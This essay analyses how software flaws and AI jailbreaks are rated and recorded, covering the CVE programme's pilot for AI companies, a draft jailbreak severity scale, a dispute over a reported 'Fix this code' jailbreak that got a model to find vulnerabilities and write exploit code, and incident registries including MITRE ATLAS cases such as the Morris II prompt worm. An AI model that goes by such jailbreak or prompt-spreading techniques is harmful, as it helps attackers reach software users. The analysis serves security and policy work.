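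The hatchway argument fits the CVE programme's rules, which exclude anything without a security impact. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation applies it by treating a function that crashes on bad input as just a bug, unless someone can cause the crash from across a trust boundary.

But the argument does not apply when the attacker's other route is also a flaw. Suppose a photo editor has two unrelated coding errors, and each lets a stranger run programs on the owner's computer. Neither error adds harm while the other exists, but both allow access that the editor should have blocked. Under the CVE rules, each should get its own identifier, because engineers can fix one without fixing the other.

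### The CVE pilot for AI companies

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can check them, so people may be tempted to discard findings that seem unlikely to matter. The CVE Program has faced this problem in its Frontier AI Researcher CNA pilot, a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. Cybersecurity Dive reported in *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status.

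The CVE Program holds these companies to a higher standard of evidence than its general rules require. They must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check its severity where practical. They must also state the type of flaw and identify the product by its repository or download. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must let the supplier assign the identifier. Otherwise, the AI company can assign one and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so.

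The pilot also has a "do not assign" rule for flaws that an installation could technically expose to untrusted input, when that installation is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. Suppose a program converts files from a laboratory's microscopes, and a model finds that a malformed file can make the program run hostile code. Somebody could put the converter on a public website and accept files from strangers, but if nobody does this or has reason to, the AI company should not assign an identifier.

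This rule is about whether attackers can reach the flaw, regardless of whether they have another route. The pilot comes closest to the alternative-route test in a list of questions that companies might ask their models to make CVE records more useful. One question is whether untrusted data that "can reach the corner case that you found" could also "have many other, more obvious but less severe consequences".

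The words "less severe" are odd, because an alternative route is a reason to discount a flaw only if that route is at least as harmful. If a stranger's file could garble the microscope's results as well as run hostile code, running the code would still be much worse, so that flaw would add nearly all of its harm. The existence of milder findings is therefore no reason to drop a severe one.

The wording may be a slip, but it makes sense on one reading. The CVE Program presents the question as a corollary to whether an environment that exposes the product to untrusted parties is at all likely. If any stranger's file could obviously ruin a laboratory's results, the staff would already keep strangers' files away from the converter. The milder consequences are then evidence that the dangerous set-up is rare, but not evidence of how bad the flaw would be if that set-up existed.

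The pilot's "do not assign" rule is, as written, compatible with the general CVE instruction to assign an identifier when in doubt. The rule applies when a company has established that the exposed set-up does not matter, and the general instruction applies when it still does not know. In practice, though, a company with a thousand machine-generated findings will be unsure about many of them, and which of the two it follows could greatly change the number of records.

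If the pilot conflicts with the general rules, the general rules should apply, because the pilot supplements rather than replaces them. On 19 August 2026 the CVE Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules. It also planned for a small group to review scope, duplicate reports and credit for discoveries, and to recommend any changes needed, so the text may not be final.

### Capability gain and the zero rule

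The alternative-route test has a much larger role for jailbreaks. It is essentially the capability-gain axis of Anthropic's draft CJS scale, on which an assessor judges how far a successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. Anthropic counts other AI models as part of that baseline, along with vulnerability scanners, published attack software and comparable publicly deployed resources.

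If the gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational", regardless of the other three axes. This is sensible up to a point, because a prompt that anyone can copy and that works every time is harmless if it produces only advice from a beginner's textbook.

Under this rule, a small disagreement about what attackers can already do could change the rating more than a large disagreement about anything else. Suppose a jailbreak scores a total of 8 on the three axes other than capability gain. If its capability gain is 1, its total is 9, but if the gain is 0, those 8 points don't count and the jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale.

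Whether an easier route exists also depends on the attacker. A published attack tool that takes years of training to operate is an alternative for an expert, but hardly one for a teenager who has never used it. Anthropic's description of capability gain emphasizes whether the output helps experts, and not only novices. That is reasonable for the most destructive attacks, but it could underrate a jailbreak that gives thousands of unskilled people an ability that only a few hundred experts had before. Such a jailbreak might lead to many more attacks, even though the worst attack would be no worse than before.

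Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with three hypothetical examples about Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in widely used logging software. In each, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw. Two of the examples are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell, so the capability gain is large. The other is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

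The examples are persuasive as ratings of jailbreaks, but they do not show that Log4Shell has become harmless. A server that still runs the old software is as open to attack as it was in 2021, and probably more so now that the method is widely known. The jailbreak has lost its importance because finding the flaw is no longer difficult.

Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what its filters should block. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. It regards finding the rest as low-risk work that it would often prefer to allow, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them. It still blocks many of these requests as a safety margin around the ones that worry it. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin has beaten a safeguard but, by Anthropic's account, has not unlocked anything the safeguard is mainly meant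 to prevent.

### The Fable 5 dispute

The best-known test of this reasoning came before Anthropic published the scale. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Within days, the US government learned of the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote exploit code for one. The technique was essentially the words "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026), which drew on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who reviewed the report.

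On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models would be subject to export controls, according to an administration official who spoke to the Washington Examiner for *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Amazon would not confirm doing any jailbreak testing. A spokesman said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

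Anthropic first responded publicly by saying that the government had found at most a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Axios reported that Anthropic officials also argued to the administration that other models could achieve the same result, which would give attackers an alternative route. Anthropic tested this claim over the next two weeks.

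Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and the eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On these results, the output in Amazon's report added little or nothing to what attackers could already get.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave a different account. He wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was not serious. The government said it was concerned that the advanced hacking abilities of Fable and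 Mythos would reach people who should not have them. Tom's Hardware also mentioned reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what other models could produce, but one demonstration gives only a lower limit on what a technique can do. If the same three words could also have unlocked the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual, weaker models would not have been an alternative route, and the added harm could have been very large. The government had reason to worry about this because only safeguards separated the public model from the restricted one.

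Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5 and had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. If that is right, the upper limit on what the technique could unlock was also low. Anthropic's published account lists the models that repeated Amazon's results, but it does not describe any attempt to push the technique towards harder tasks, which would have been more informative.

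The available outside opinion mostly favours Anthropic. Moussouris, who has worked on security at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, agreed that the jailbreak was easy but argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. Her view deserves weight, although she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested its safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

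The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new filter against the reported technique. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, a person using Amazon's technique may still get much the same answer. If Anthropic was right that attackers had alternatives, the new filter inconvenienced programmers and made almost no difference to attackers.

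Anthropic announced its severity framework the same day and published the fuller draft, with the zero rule, in July. If an assessor accepts Anthropic's test results, that rule gives the Amazon finding the lowest possible rating, which means Anthropic wrote a standard after the dispute that would have settled it in Anthropic's favor. That is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but not enough to reject it, because Amazon, whose researchers made the original report, helped draft it, and Chen had been using similar reasoning on Windows reports for nearly twenty years. The rule needs testing on cases in which Anthropic has no stake.

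### Where the subtraction goes wrong

The test fails most easily when flaws work only in combination. Suppose the bank has the pair described earlier, a username leak and a password reset. A thief can already take £5,000 by stealing post (again an invented figure). Neither flaw alone improves on that, but together they let the thief take £60,000. Whichever flaw the company assesses first adds nothing and the other then adds £55,000, so the order in which the reports arrive determines which flaw looks serious.

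Microsoft uses the term "defence-in-depth features" for protections that make attacks harder without reliably stopping them, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Microsoft considers that a way round such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs another flaw or a trick such as deceiving the user. It therefore does not normally issue an update for it, although its bounty programmes pay for reports of ways round many of these features.

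The CJS scale lets assessors raise a rating for combined findings, but it is unclear from the draft whether they can still do so once a capability gain of zero has ended the scoring. They should be able to, because this exception ought to cover jailbreaks that are useless by themselves.

A different error appears when several companies have the same flaw. Suppose three companies' chatbots can all be jailbroken into helping a thief steal £40,000, and the next best method yields £5,000. Each company compares its chatbot with the other two and concludes that its own jailbreak adds no harm. Fixing one model alone would indeed not stop the thief, but fixing all three would reduce the most the thief could steal from £40,000 to £5,000. CERT/CC's 2025 note describes jailbreaks that worked against many vendors' models, the sort of finding that could go unreported because of this error.

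There is no sign that AI companies have agreed to excuse one another like this. But Anthropic's comparison relied partly on competitors' products, and five of the eight models it named for the exploit demonstration were its own. A company that sells both the flawed model and the alternative has some control over the baseline. This may not matter much in the Fable 5 case, since Anthropic regards the work involved as legitimate on any of its models. It would matter for a task that none of its models should do, because the comparison would then show only that several safeguards had failed.

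One way to avoid the circle is to compare a jailbreak only with tools that will remain available whatever AI companies do, such as published scanners or models whose weights people have already downloaded. A company can add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Comparing only with these tools would make more jailbreaks count, including some that are harmless in practice as long as competing models stay as they are.

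The worst possible harm is also a poor guide to what attackers will choose. The helpline fraud in the bank example can yield more than the chatbot, but suppose the clerks catch most attempts:

| Route | Amount if it works | Chance of success | Cost to the thief | Average return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpline | £100,000 | 20% | £5,000 | £15,000 |
| Chatbot | £40,000 | 90% | £1,000 | £35,000 |

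An easier route can matter even when it leads to less harm. The chatbot flaw doesn't increase the most a thief could steal, but it raises the thief's average return by £20,000, so a sensible thief would use it.

The same adjustment can make a jailbreak more or less serious. A model that finds in ten minutes what would take an expert with a scanner a week saves the attacker work, even if the result is identical. But Anthropic reviews past use of its models for patterns of misuse, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden might prefer a weaker model running on their own computer. The CJS scale counts the attacker's effort under its ease axis, though the zero rule can remove effort from the calculation altogether, and none of the axes measures the chance of getting caught.

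Any result of this test goes out of date. In the Log4Shell examples, the baseline rises as tools improve, so the same jailbreak matters less. The bank's chatbot flaw mattered more after the bank fixed its helpline, because the fix lowered the baseline. A company that relies on the test should therefore record the date and the alternatives it compared, so that if one of those alternatives closes, someone can find the old reports that depended on it.

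### Existence, severity and reporting

Only Chen's narrow form of the comparison, where the attacker already has the authority to do the harm, works as a test of whether a flaw exists. Routes that depend on other weaknesses should not count. If they did, a company that fixed its own product could create a vulnerability in somebody else's unchanged product by closing the other route. The CVE rules do recognise new vulnerabilities in unchanged products, such as those with outdated encryption, but in those cases attackers have become able to exploit the weakness itself.

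Recording redundant flaws also has a practical use, because engineers may need a common name for a flaw even if none of them plans to fix it. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the CVE Program's July 2026 forum that CVE is a naming system, and Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made the related point that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether it should be fixed first.

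The test is much better suited to judging severity. A team with time for one repair should choose the one that hinders attackers most, which depends on what else they could try. The comparison should assume the same kind of attacker, account for cost and the risk of detection, and assess flaws together when they combine or when several products share them. With those adjustments, Anthropic was probably right that the output in Amazon's report was minor, though it is less certain how far the technique could have gone.

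The existence of an easier or more harmful route is a weak reason not to report a flaw. A researcher who finds a jailbreak seldom knows what every other tool can do, and a company seldom knows which unfixed flaws its competitors have. Only someone who receives reports from all of them could notice that three companies were each discounting a flaw because attackers could use the other two companies' systems instead, or that two findings that were harmless separately were dangerous together.

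This problem is harder to fix once reporting depends on a severity rating. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly when anyone identifies a "significant" jailbreak. If it uses the CJS scale to decide which jailbreaks are significant, the zero rule would exclude findings like Amazon's, and officials might not hear from Anthropic about the kind of report that led them to impose export controls.

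## How do AI incident databases decide what to record?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) would probably not record Amazon's Fable 5 finding as an incident, whatever capability gain an assessor assigned to it. The AIID's editors look for an event in which someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and Amazon's researchers demonstrated a weakness. Even a sophisticated attack usually doesn't qualify if it was only carried out in a laboratory, though a simple chatbot error that costs one person their savings can.

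The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of editing rules, because computer scientists and philosophers have long argued about what artificial intelligence is. Atherton and McGregor published the second version of the rules on 1 October 2026. The rules are defaults, and editors may depart from them when following them would make a record less accurate or less fair. Editors record what public sources allege without ruling on whether each claim is true, and they use words such as "reportedly" in titles when the facts are in doubt.

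### The five questions

An editor with a new submission asks:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the event?
4. Did anyone or anything suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A newspaper article about the spread of facial recognition in shops fails the first question, but a well-sourced article about a shop that threw out a customer because its system misidentified her as a thief passes all five.

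For the third question, editors use a but-for test. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. Suppose a gang posts scam letters and uses a chatbot to correct the spelling. The victims would probably have lost their money anyway, so the case fails the test. If the gang instead clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money, the fraud depends on the clone, so the case passes. The test resembles the alternative-route argument about jailbreaks, but it concerns one particular harm, so it doesn't matter that the gang could have robbed the father in some other way.

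The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not record an event just because it involves an AI company or project. If a company collects employees' data to train a model and then exposes that data through badly set permissions, the database excludes the leak, because AI was only the reason for collecting the data.

The threshold for harm is fairly low. An unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify, but ordinary inconvenience does not. Atherton and McGregor describe the difference as "a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". A chatbot outage is an incident if it interrupts emergency care, but not if it only draws complaints, even thousands of them. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer catches it in a private draft, that is only a product error. It becomes an incident once the lawyer files it with a court,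 even if a correction follows, because other people have had to deal with it.

Some kinds of material are presumptively excluded:

- forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product
- benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing or private drafts
- proof-of-concept attacks that have led to no harm or credible near harm outside the demonstration
- routine outages
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data
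- statistics that nobody can trace to identifiable events.

A source on one of these subjects can still qualify if it documents a specific event that passes the causal and harm tests. For example, a failure during testing may become an incident if it affects someone outside the test.

### Near harm

The AIID records near harm as well as harm, but an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is near harm. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed, even if the robot had moved in exactly the same way until then.

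The rule keeps the AIID from filling up with every refusal and automatic shutdown. It also means the database will rarely show how often a safeguard alone kept a machine from injuring someone, which engineers would want to know.

It is not always clear whether an intervention came from outside the AI system, because the guide's definition of a system can include human operators and an organisation's working procedures. If the factory pays the worker to watch the robot and cut the power when necessary, she is arguably part of the system and her intervention is a safeguard that worked, whereas she is outside it if she just happened to be walking past. Similarly, in the hypothetical bank chatbot case, an employee who happens to notice a suspicious transfer is an outside intervention, but one whose job is to approve every change the chatbot makes may not be. The bank employee in the guide's example,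 who stops a customer paying a voice-cloning scammer, is more clearly outside, since the bank has no part in the scammer's system.

An attempted attack can also qualify if a documented chain of events involved a real target and a credible risk of harm, and an outside intervention, a failed step or an independent circumstance prevented that harm. The "failed step" condition is looser than the robot rule, because a step can fail when a built-in filter works. Editors are not supposed to treat every blocked attempt as near harm, so they have to decide which attempts failed by luck.

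### Reports, incidents and variants

A *report* in the AIID is a source document, such as a news article, court filing or regulator's notice. An *incident* is a short account of one event, which the editors write and link to all the reports about it. In 2024 the database held more than 3,000 reports on more than 750 incidents, roughly four per incident.

Databases seldom record later developments as new incidents. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record. They usually handle lawsuits, recalls and apologies the same way. The incident keeps the date of the original event, and editors use the date of a lawsuit only if they cannot establish when the harm occurred.

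To count as a *variant* of a known incident, a separate event must normally involve the same AI system and have substantially similar causes and harms. If the system involved in either event is unknown, the guide recommends linking them as related incidents instead.

Campaigns are harder to count. A coordinated operation with the same people, tools, targets and aim can be a single incident. An event within it can also have its own record if sources document it independently and a separate entry would be useful. Editors should not create a record for every post, payment or victim.

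Suppose a gang spends March phoning parents in Britain, using cloned voices of their children. The police announce that the gang targeted 60 families, and four newspapers report the announcement. Two local papers describe individual cases. A retired teacher in Leeds lost £80,000 and had to sell her house, and a bank clerk in Cardiff persuaded a man not to send £20,000. In October some of the victims sue the company that made the voice-cloning tool. In December a charity reports that such scams are increasing, but describes no individual cases.

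| Material | New incidents | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Police announcement and four newspaper articles | 1 | The gang ran one bounded operation |
| Story about the Leeds teacher | 1 | It documents a distinct victim and consequence |
| Story about the Cardiff man | 1 | It documents a near harm, with an outside intervention |
| The other 58 families | 0 | No source describes them separately |
| Lawsuit | 0 | It is a later stage of the same events |
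| Charity's report | 0 | It describes a pattern, so editors file it as an issue |

The editors would thus record three incidents from nine source documents and 60 families, and link them as related. Another editor could reasonably create only one, reasoning that separate entries for Leeds and Cardiff would help nobody. If a second gang used the same tool in the same way in June, editors could record its campaign as a variant, but they may give it a full incident if the variant label would hide that different people were responsible.

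The CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities counts flaws separately if engineers could fix them separately, while the AI Incident Database (AIID) counts documented episodes that someone might want to look up. The AIID's total is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims.

### Why the AIID added issues

The AI Incident Database (AIID) launched in November 2020 with no category for dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. Within two years, it had a backlog of relevant reports that described no event that qualified as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed calling these *issues*. In a blog post on the change, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of research showing that small alterations to a street sign could fool an AI system. The weakness counted as an issue because nobody had yet exploited it.

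Facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints was a harder case. The AIID had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using it on Palestinians, but none identified a person whom the system had mistaken for someone else. The reports could have failed the but-for test even if editors had argued that the system's existence violated people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination, because human guards might have imposed much the same harms without it. Editors could still keep the reports in the database as issues until evidence of a specific misidentification emerged.

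McGregor and colleagues also argued that a second tier would be useful if countries ever penalised companies for failing to disclose incidents. A company unsure whether an event qualified could file it under the lower tier first and settle the classification later. This is a good reason for a mandatory scheme to have two tiers, but it matters less for the AIID, which cannot penalise anyone.

They introduced variants at the same time, because a single model can make the same mistake thousands of times and editors could not write up each one. They proposed numbering variants under the original incident, so the third variant of incident 101 would be 101.3. A prefix would identify the database, in case other countries set up their own.

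### Cases with no clear beginning, end or cause

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the collection and describes four kinds of case that editors still found difficult, even with the categories.

Some events have no clear start or end date. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database (AIID) records the whole scandal as one incident, though an editor could argue that each family suffered a separate one.

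Some kinds of events happen repeatedly, and the sources often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. For example, one record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Recording similar events as variants of one incident helps only when someone can tell that they have the same cause.

A third group involves harm to society that may not be visible in any one person. For example, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any particular viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues explained that the AIID chose to index such cases. The 2026 guide appears stricter, since it treats statistical disparities without identifiable events as issues. An editor might file the YouTube findings differently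 today, so trends in this kind of incident could partly reflect rule changes.

Finally, some facts are unavailable or no longer exist, because a company may have kept no logs or may have changed the model since. The but-for test also depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Mandatory reporting would give editors more information, but Paeth and colleagues argue that it would still leave gaps.

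Incident databases deal with uncertainty mainly by recording it. One classification scheme, which covered 188 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) at the time, labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage that supports it. Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms such as injuries from intangible ones such as damage to rights. Its developers refined their definitions repeatedly, but trained annotators using a shared manual still sometimes disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred. Separate registries are unlikely to agree more often.

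### The OECD's definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. If the event could plausibly lead to an incident, it is a hazard. The OECD wrote these definitions so that governments could adapt them.

The OECD's notes to its definitions classify near misses as hazards, though other accounts of its terms differ on this point. If a worker prevents harm by cutting the power to a dangerous robot, the event is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident in the AIID. In 2024 the AIID's editors planned to bring their "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", which would not by itself remove this difference. Their 2026 guide still uses "issue".

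The notes also define the categories broadly. Misuse counts, as does psychological harm, and financial loss is a form of harm to property. An incident can occur before a company releases anything, for example if training a model infringes copyright. Worse cases fall into two higher tiers, serious incidents and disasters. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

The definition of a hazard depends heavily on how "plausibly" is interpreted. A proof-of-concept attack would usually qualify, and so might a flaw that nobody has exploited. The OECD says that AI models in general are not hazards, but it sets no minimum probability, so two governments using the same wording could record very different numbers of hazards.

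### The OECD's news monitor

The OECD's public registry is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. Since November 2024, the monitor has sorted them in several steps:

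1. A small language model removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
2. A larger model labels the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the country and type of harm.
5. The software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model decides whether to merge them.

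The third step can make an event's status depend on how journalists wrote about it. If three newspapers cover a voice-cloning fraud and two of them write mainly about the danger to other families, the models might label those two articles hazards. The monitor would then list the fraud as a hazard, even though someone had lost money.

Timing also affects the count. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event by mistake. The October lawsuit against the voice-cloning company would probably get its own entry unless the merging step combined it with the March incident, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to that incident.

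The OECD says in one place that its monitor records around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it averages 30. Its front page has listed about 19,500 in total. That is many times the AIID's 2024 figure, but the monitor includes hazards and may split one event into several. One entry there is a warning, linked to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices. AIID editors would exclude a forecast like that by default.

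The monitor is still useful because it can cover far more news than a small team could read, and its daily updates may reveal a new type of fraud before an editor has finished writing up the first case. Its totals need more caution than its individual entries, which a reader can check against the original articles.

### MITRE's sharing scheme

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative collects reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use. These are reports that companies would not want to publish. MITRE launched the initiative in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised information about other incidents.

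The exchange gives companies a reason to take part. A bank that reports an attack on its chatbot may learn how criminals attacked another bank, and neither bank has to admit the problem publicly. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who directed the related programmes at MITRE, explained that a data-sharing agreement covers the reports and that MITRE keeps them in a protected database. The reports follow a standard format for sharing information about cyberattacks so that security teams can combine them with their other records.

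Liaghati and Baker also invited organisations to submit successful red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The AIID would normally file such an exercise as an issue at most. Case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can likewise come from realistic exercises as well as real attacks. One describes Morris II, a worm that researchers built to spread between AI email assistants. Each infected assistant copies the worm's hostile prompt into its automatic replies and can leak personal data.

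Another ATLAS case, ShadowRay, had real victims but might still fail the AIID's tests. Ray is software that companies use to run AI programs across many computers. Its default settings let strangers submit jobs without authorisation, but people disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans did not include it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers used it for seven months to steal information and computing power, and cites an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. An AIID editor could reasonably conclude that an ordinary access flaw caused the theft and that the computers just happened to be running AI.

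Both registries should accept the case of two people in China who used fake video to fool a facial recognition system. They gained access to a tax system, issued false invoices and stole $77 million. The case qualifies because the AI system's mistake let them in and led to an actual loss.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies, monthly updates and a faster process for analysing major incidents. It gives no figure for the private reports organisations have submitted, so it is difficult to judge how well the exchange is working.

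### What each registry misses

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on public documents, people who submit them and editors with time to read them. By 2024, 96 named people had submitted reports. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language news. They also expect it to miss harms inside private organisations and harms to marginalised groups. Court filings and regulators' notices can fill some gaps if someone finds them.

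Trends in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are hard to interpret. TIME reported that AIID incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had passed the previous year's by October. It attributed part of the increase to greater media attention. Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. A chatbot with 500 million users will probably appear in more incidents than one with a million, even if it is less likely to harm any particular user, and the AIID doesn't record how many people use each product.

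The OECD's monitor depends even more on the press. It doesn't yet include court rulings or regulators' decisions, and the OECD is still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using a reporting framework with 29 criteria. The monitor's front page shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. That share could fall because AI has become safer, or because newspapers publish more about AI companies' profits. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage. This is a sensible use of the data, but it cannot show whether a theme that receives less coverage has become less dangerous.

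MITRE can learn about attacks that no journalist has heard of, but only if an organisation notices them and decides to report them. Companies with good security teams are more likely to do both. Outsiders can't search the private reports, so they can't check which industries or kinds of harm are missing.

All three could easily miss the errors of a benefits office whose software wrongly rejects a few applicants each week. The applicants may not know that software was involved, and no newspaper may find any one rejection interesting enough to report. The office could submit the errors to MITRE, but it would first have to recognise them, and it has little reason to look for them when MITRE's scheme offers information about cyberattacks in return.

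## When does a near-miss count?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study in which 82% of the safety incidents reported by hospital staff caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near-misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI systems fail in similar proportions, a registry that records only harmful incidents will miss most of the evidence about what goes wrong.

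Wei and Heim compared reporting schemes in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They define a near-miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. They acknowledge that a registry could not apply this definition as it stands. It would require a report on every message that a spam filter catches, since each one could have caused harm.

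A reporting scheme also has to specify which harm an event nearly caused. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) considered both incidents near-misses. That label clearly fits the May incident, but the March incident was both a theft of credits and a near-miss for the leak of sensitive information, which worried METR more. A form with only a yes-or-no field for whether harm occurred could not record both the theft and the near-miss.

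### How close, what stopped it, and whether it could happen again

Suppose a thief gets the bank's chatbot to change the address on a customer's account, then tries to move £40,000 and fails. Whether this counts as a near-miss depends on how the attempt failed.

How close a near-miss came depends on how many more things had to go wrong before the customer lost money. If the thief had already ordered the transfer, only one more thing had to go wrong, compared with several if the chatbot refused the thief's first message.

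The reason the attempt failed matters because some obstacles are more dependable than others. A fraud check that examines every transfer will probably work tomorrow too, but a clerk who happens to recognise the customer's name may not be there. The AIID's rule that near harm needs an intervention from outside the system follows similar reasoning.

The bank should also ask whether the same thing could happen again. If it retired the chatbot the next day, a record of the attempt would be of little use to its own staff but might still help another bank with the same product.

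| How the attempt ended | One step from harm? | Stopped by something other than a designed safeguard? | Could it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief mistyped his own account number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk who knew the customer happened to see the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The automatic fraud check blocked the order | Yes | No | Yes |
| The chatbot refused the thief's first message | No | No | Yes |
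| The thief mistyped his account number, and the bank retired the chatbot the next day | Yes | Yes | No |

A scheme based only on closeness would record four of these five attempts, and one based only on what stopped the thief would record three. A scheme based only on recurrence would also record four, but with the refused message in place of the retired chatbot. A scheme that required an attempt to meet all three criteria would record two.

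The fraud check is the hardest case. If it is the bank's last safeguard, staff should want to know each time it has to act, because every earlier safeguard has failed. It may be better to ask how many safeguards were left than whether one worked. A refusal by the chatbot is routine if the fraud check and the clerks could still have stopped the transfer. But somebody must list the safeguards in order beforehand, which is much easier for a bank transfer than for an AI agent that can try many ways to reach the same goal.

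### The case for a low threshold

Near-misses can reveal a failing safeguard sooner than harm does, simply because there are more of them. Suppose thieves make 1,000 attempts a year on the bank's chatbot. A filter stops 99% of them, and clerks catch 90% of the rest:

Thefts = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 a year

Near-misses = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9 a year

If the filter gets worse and stops only 98%, the bank can expect two thefts and 18 near-misses a year. Two thefts would be weak evidence that the filter had changed, because even before the change the bank would have had two or more in about one year in four by chance. It would have had 18 or more near-misses in only about one year in 200. Counting near-misses would therefore give staff good reason to check the filter within a year, whereas they might take several years to notice the problem from thefts alone.

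The example assumes that attempts are independent and that clerks report everything they catch, though reporting in real schemes is far from complete. But Wei and Heim cite research in which reducing near-misses reduced harmful events, so the argument has some empirical support.

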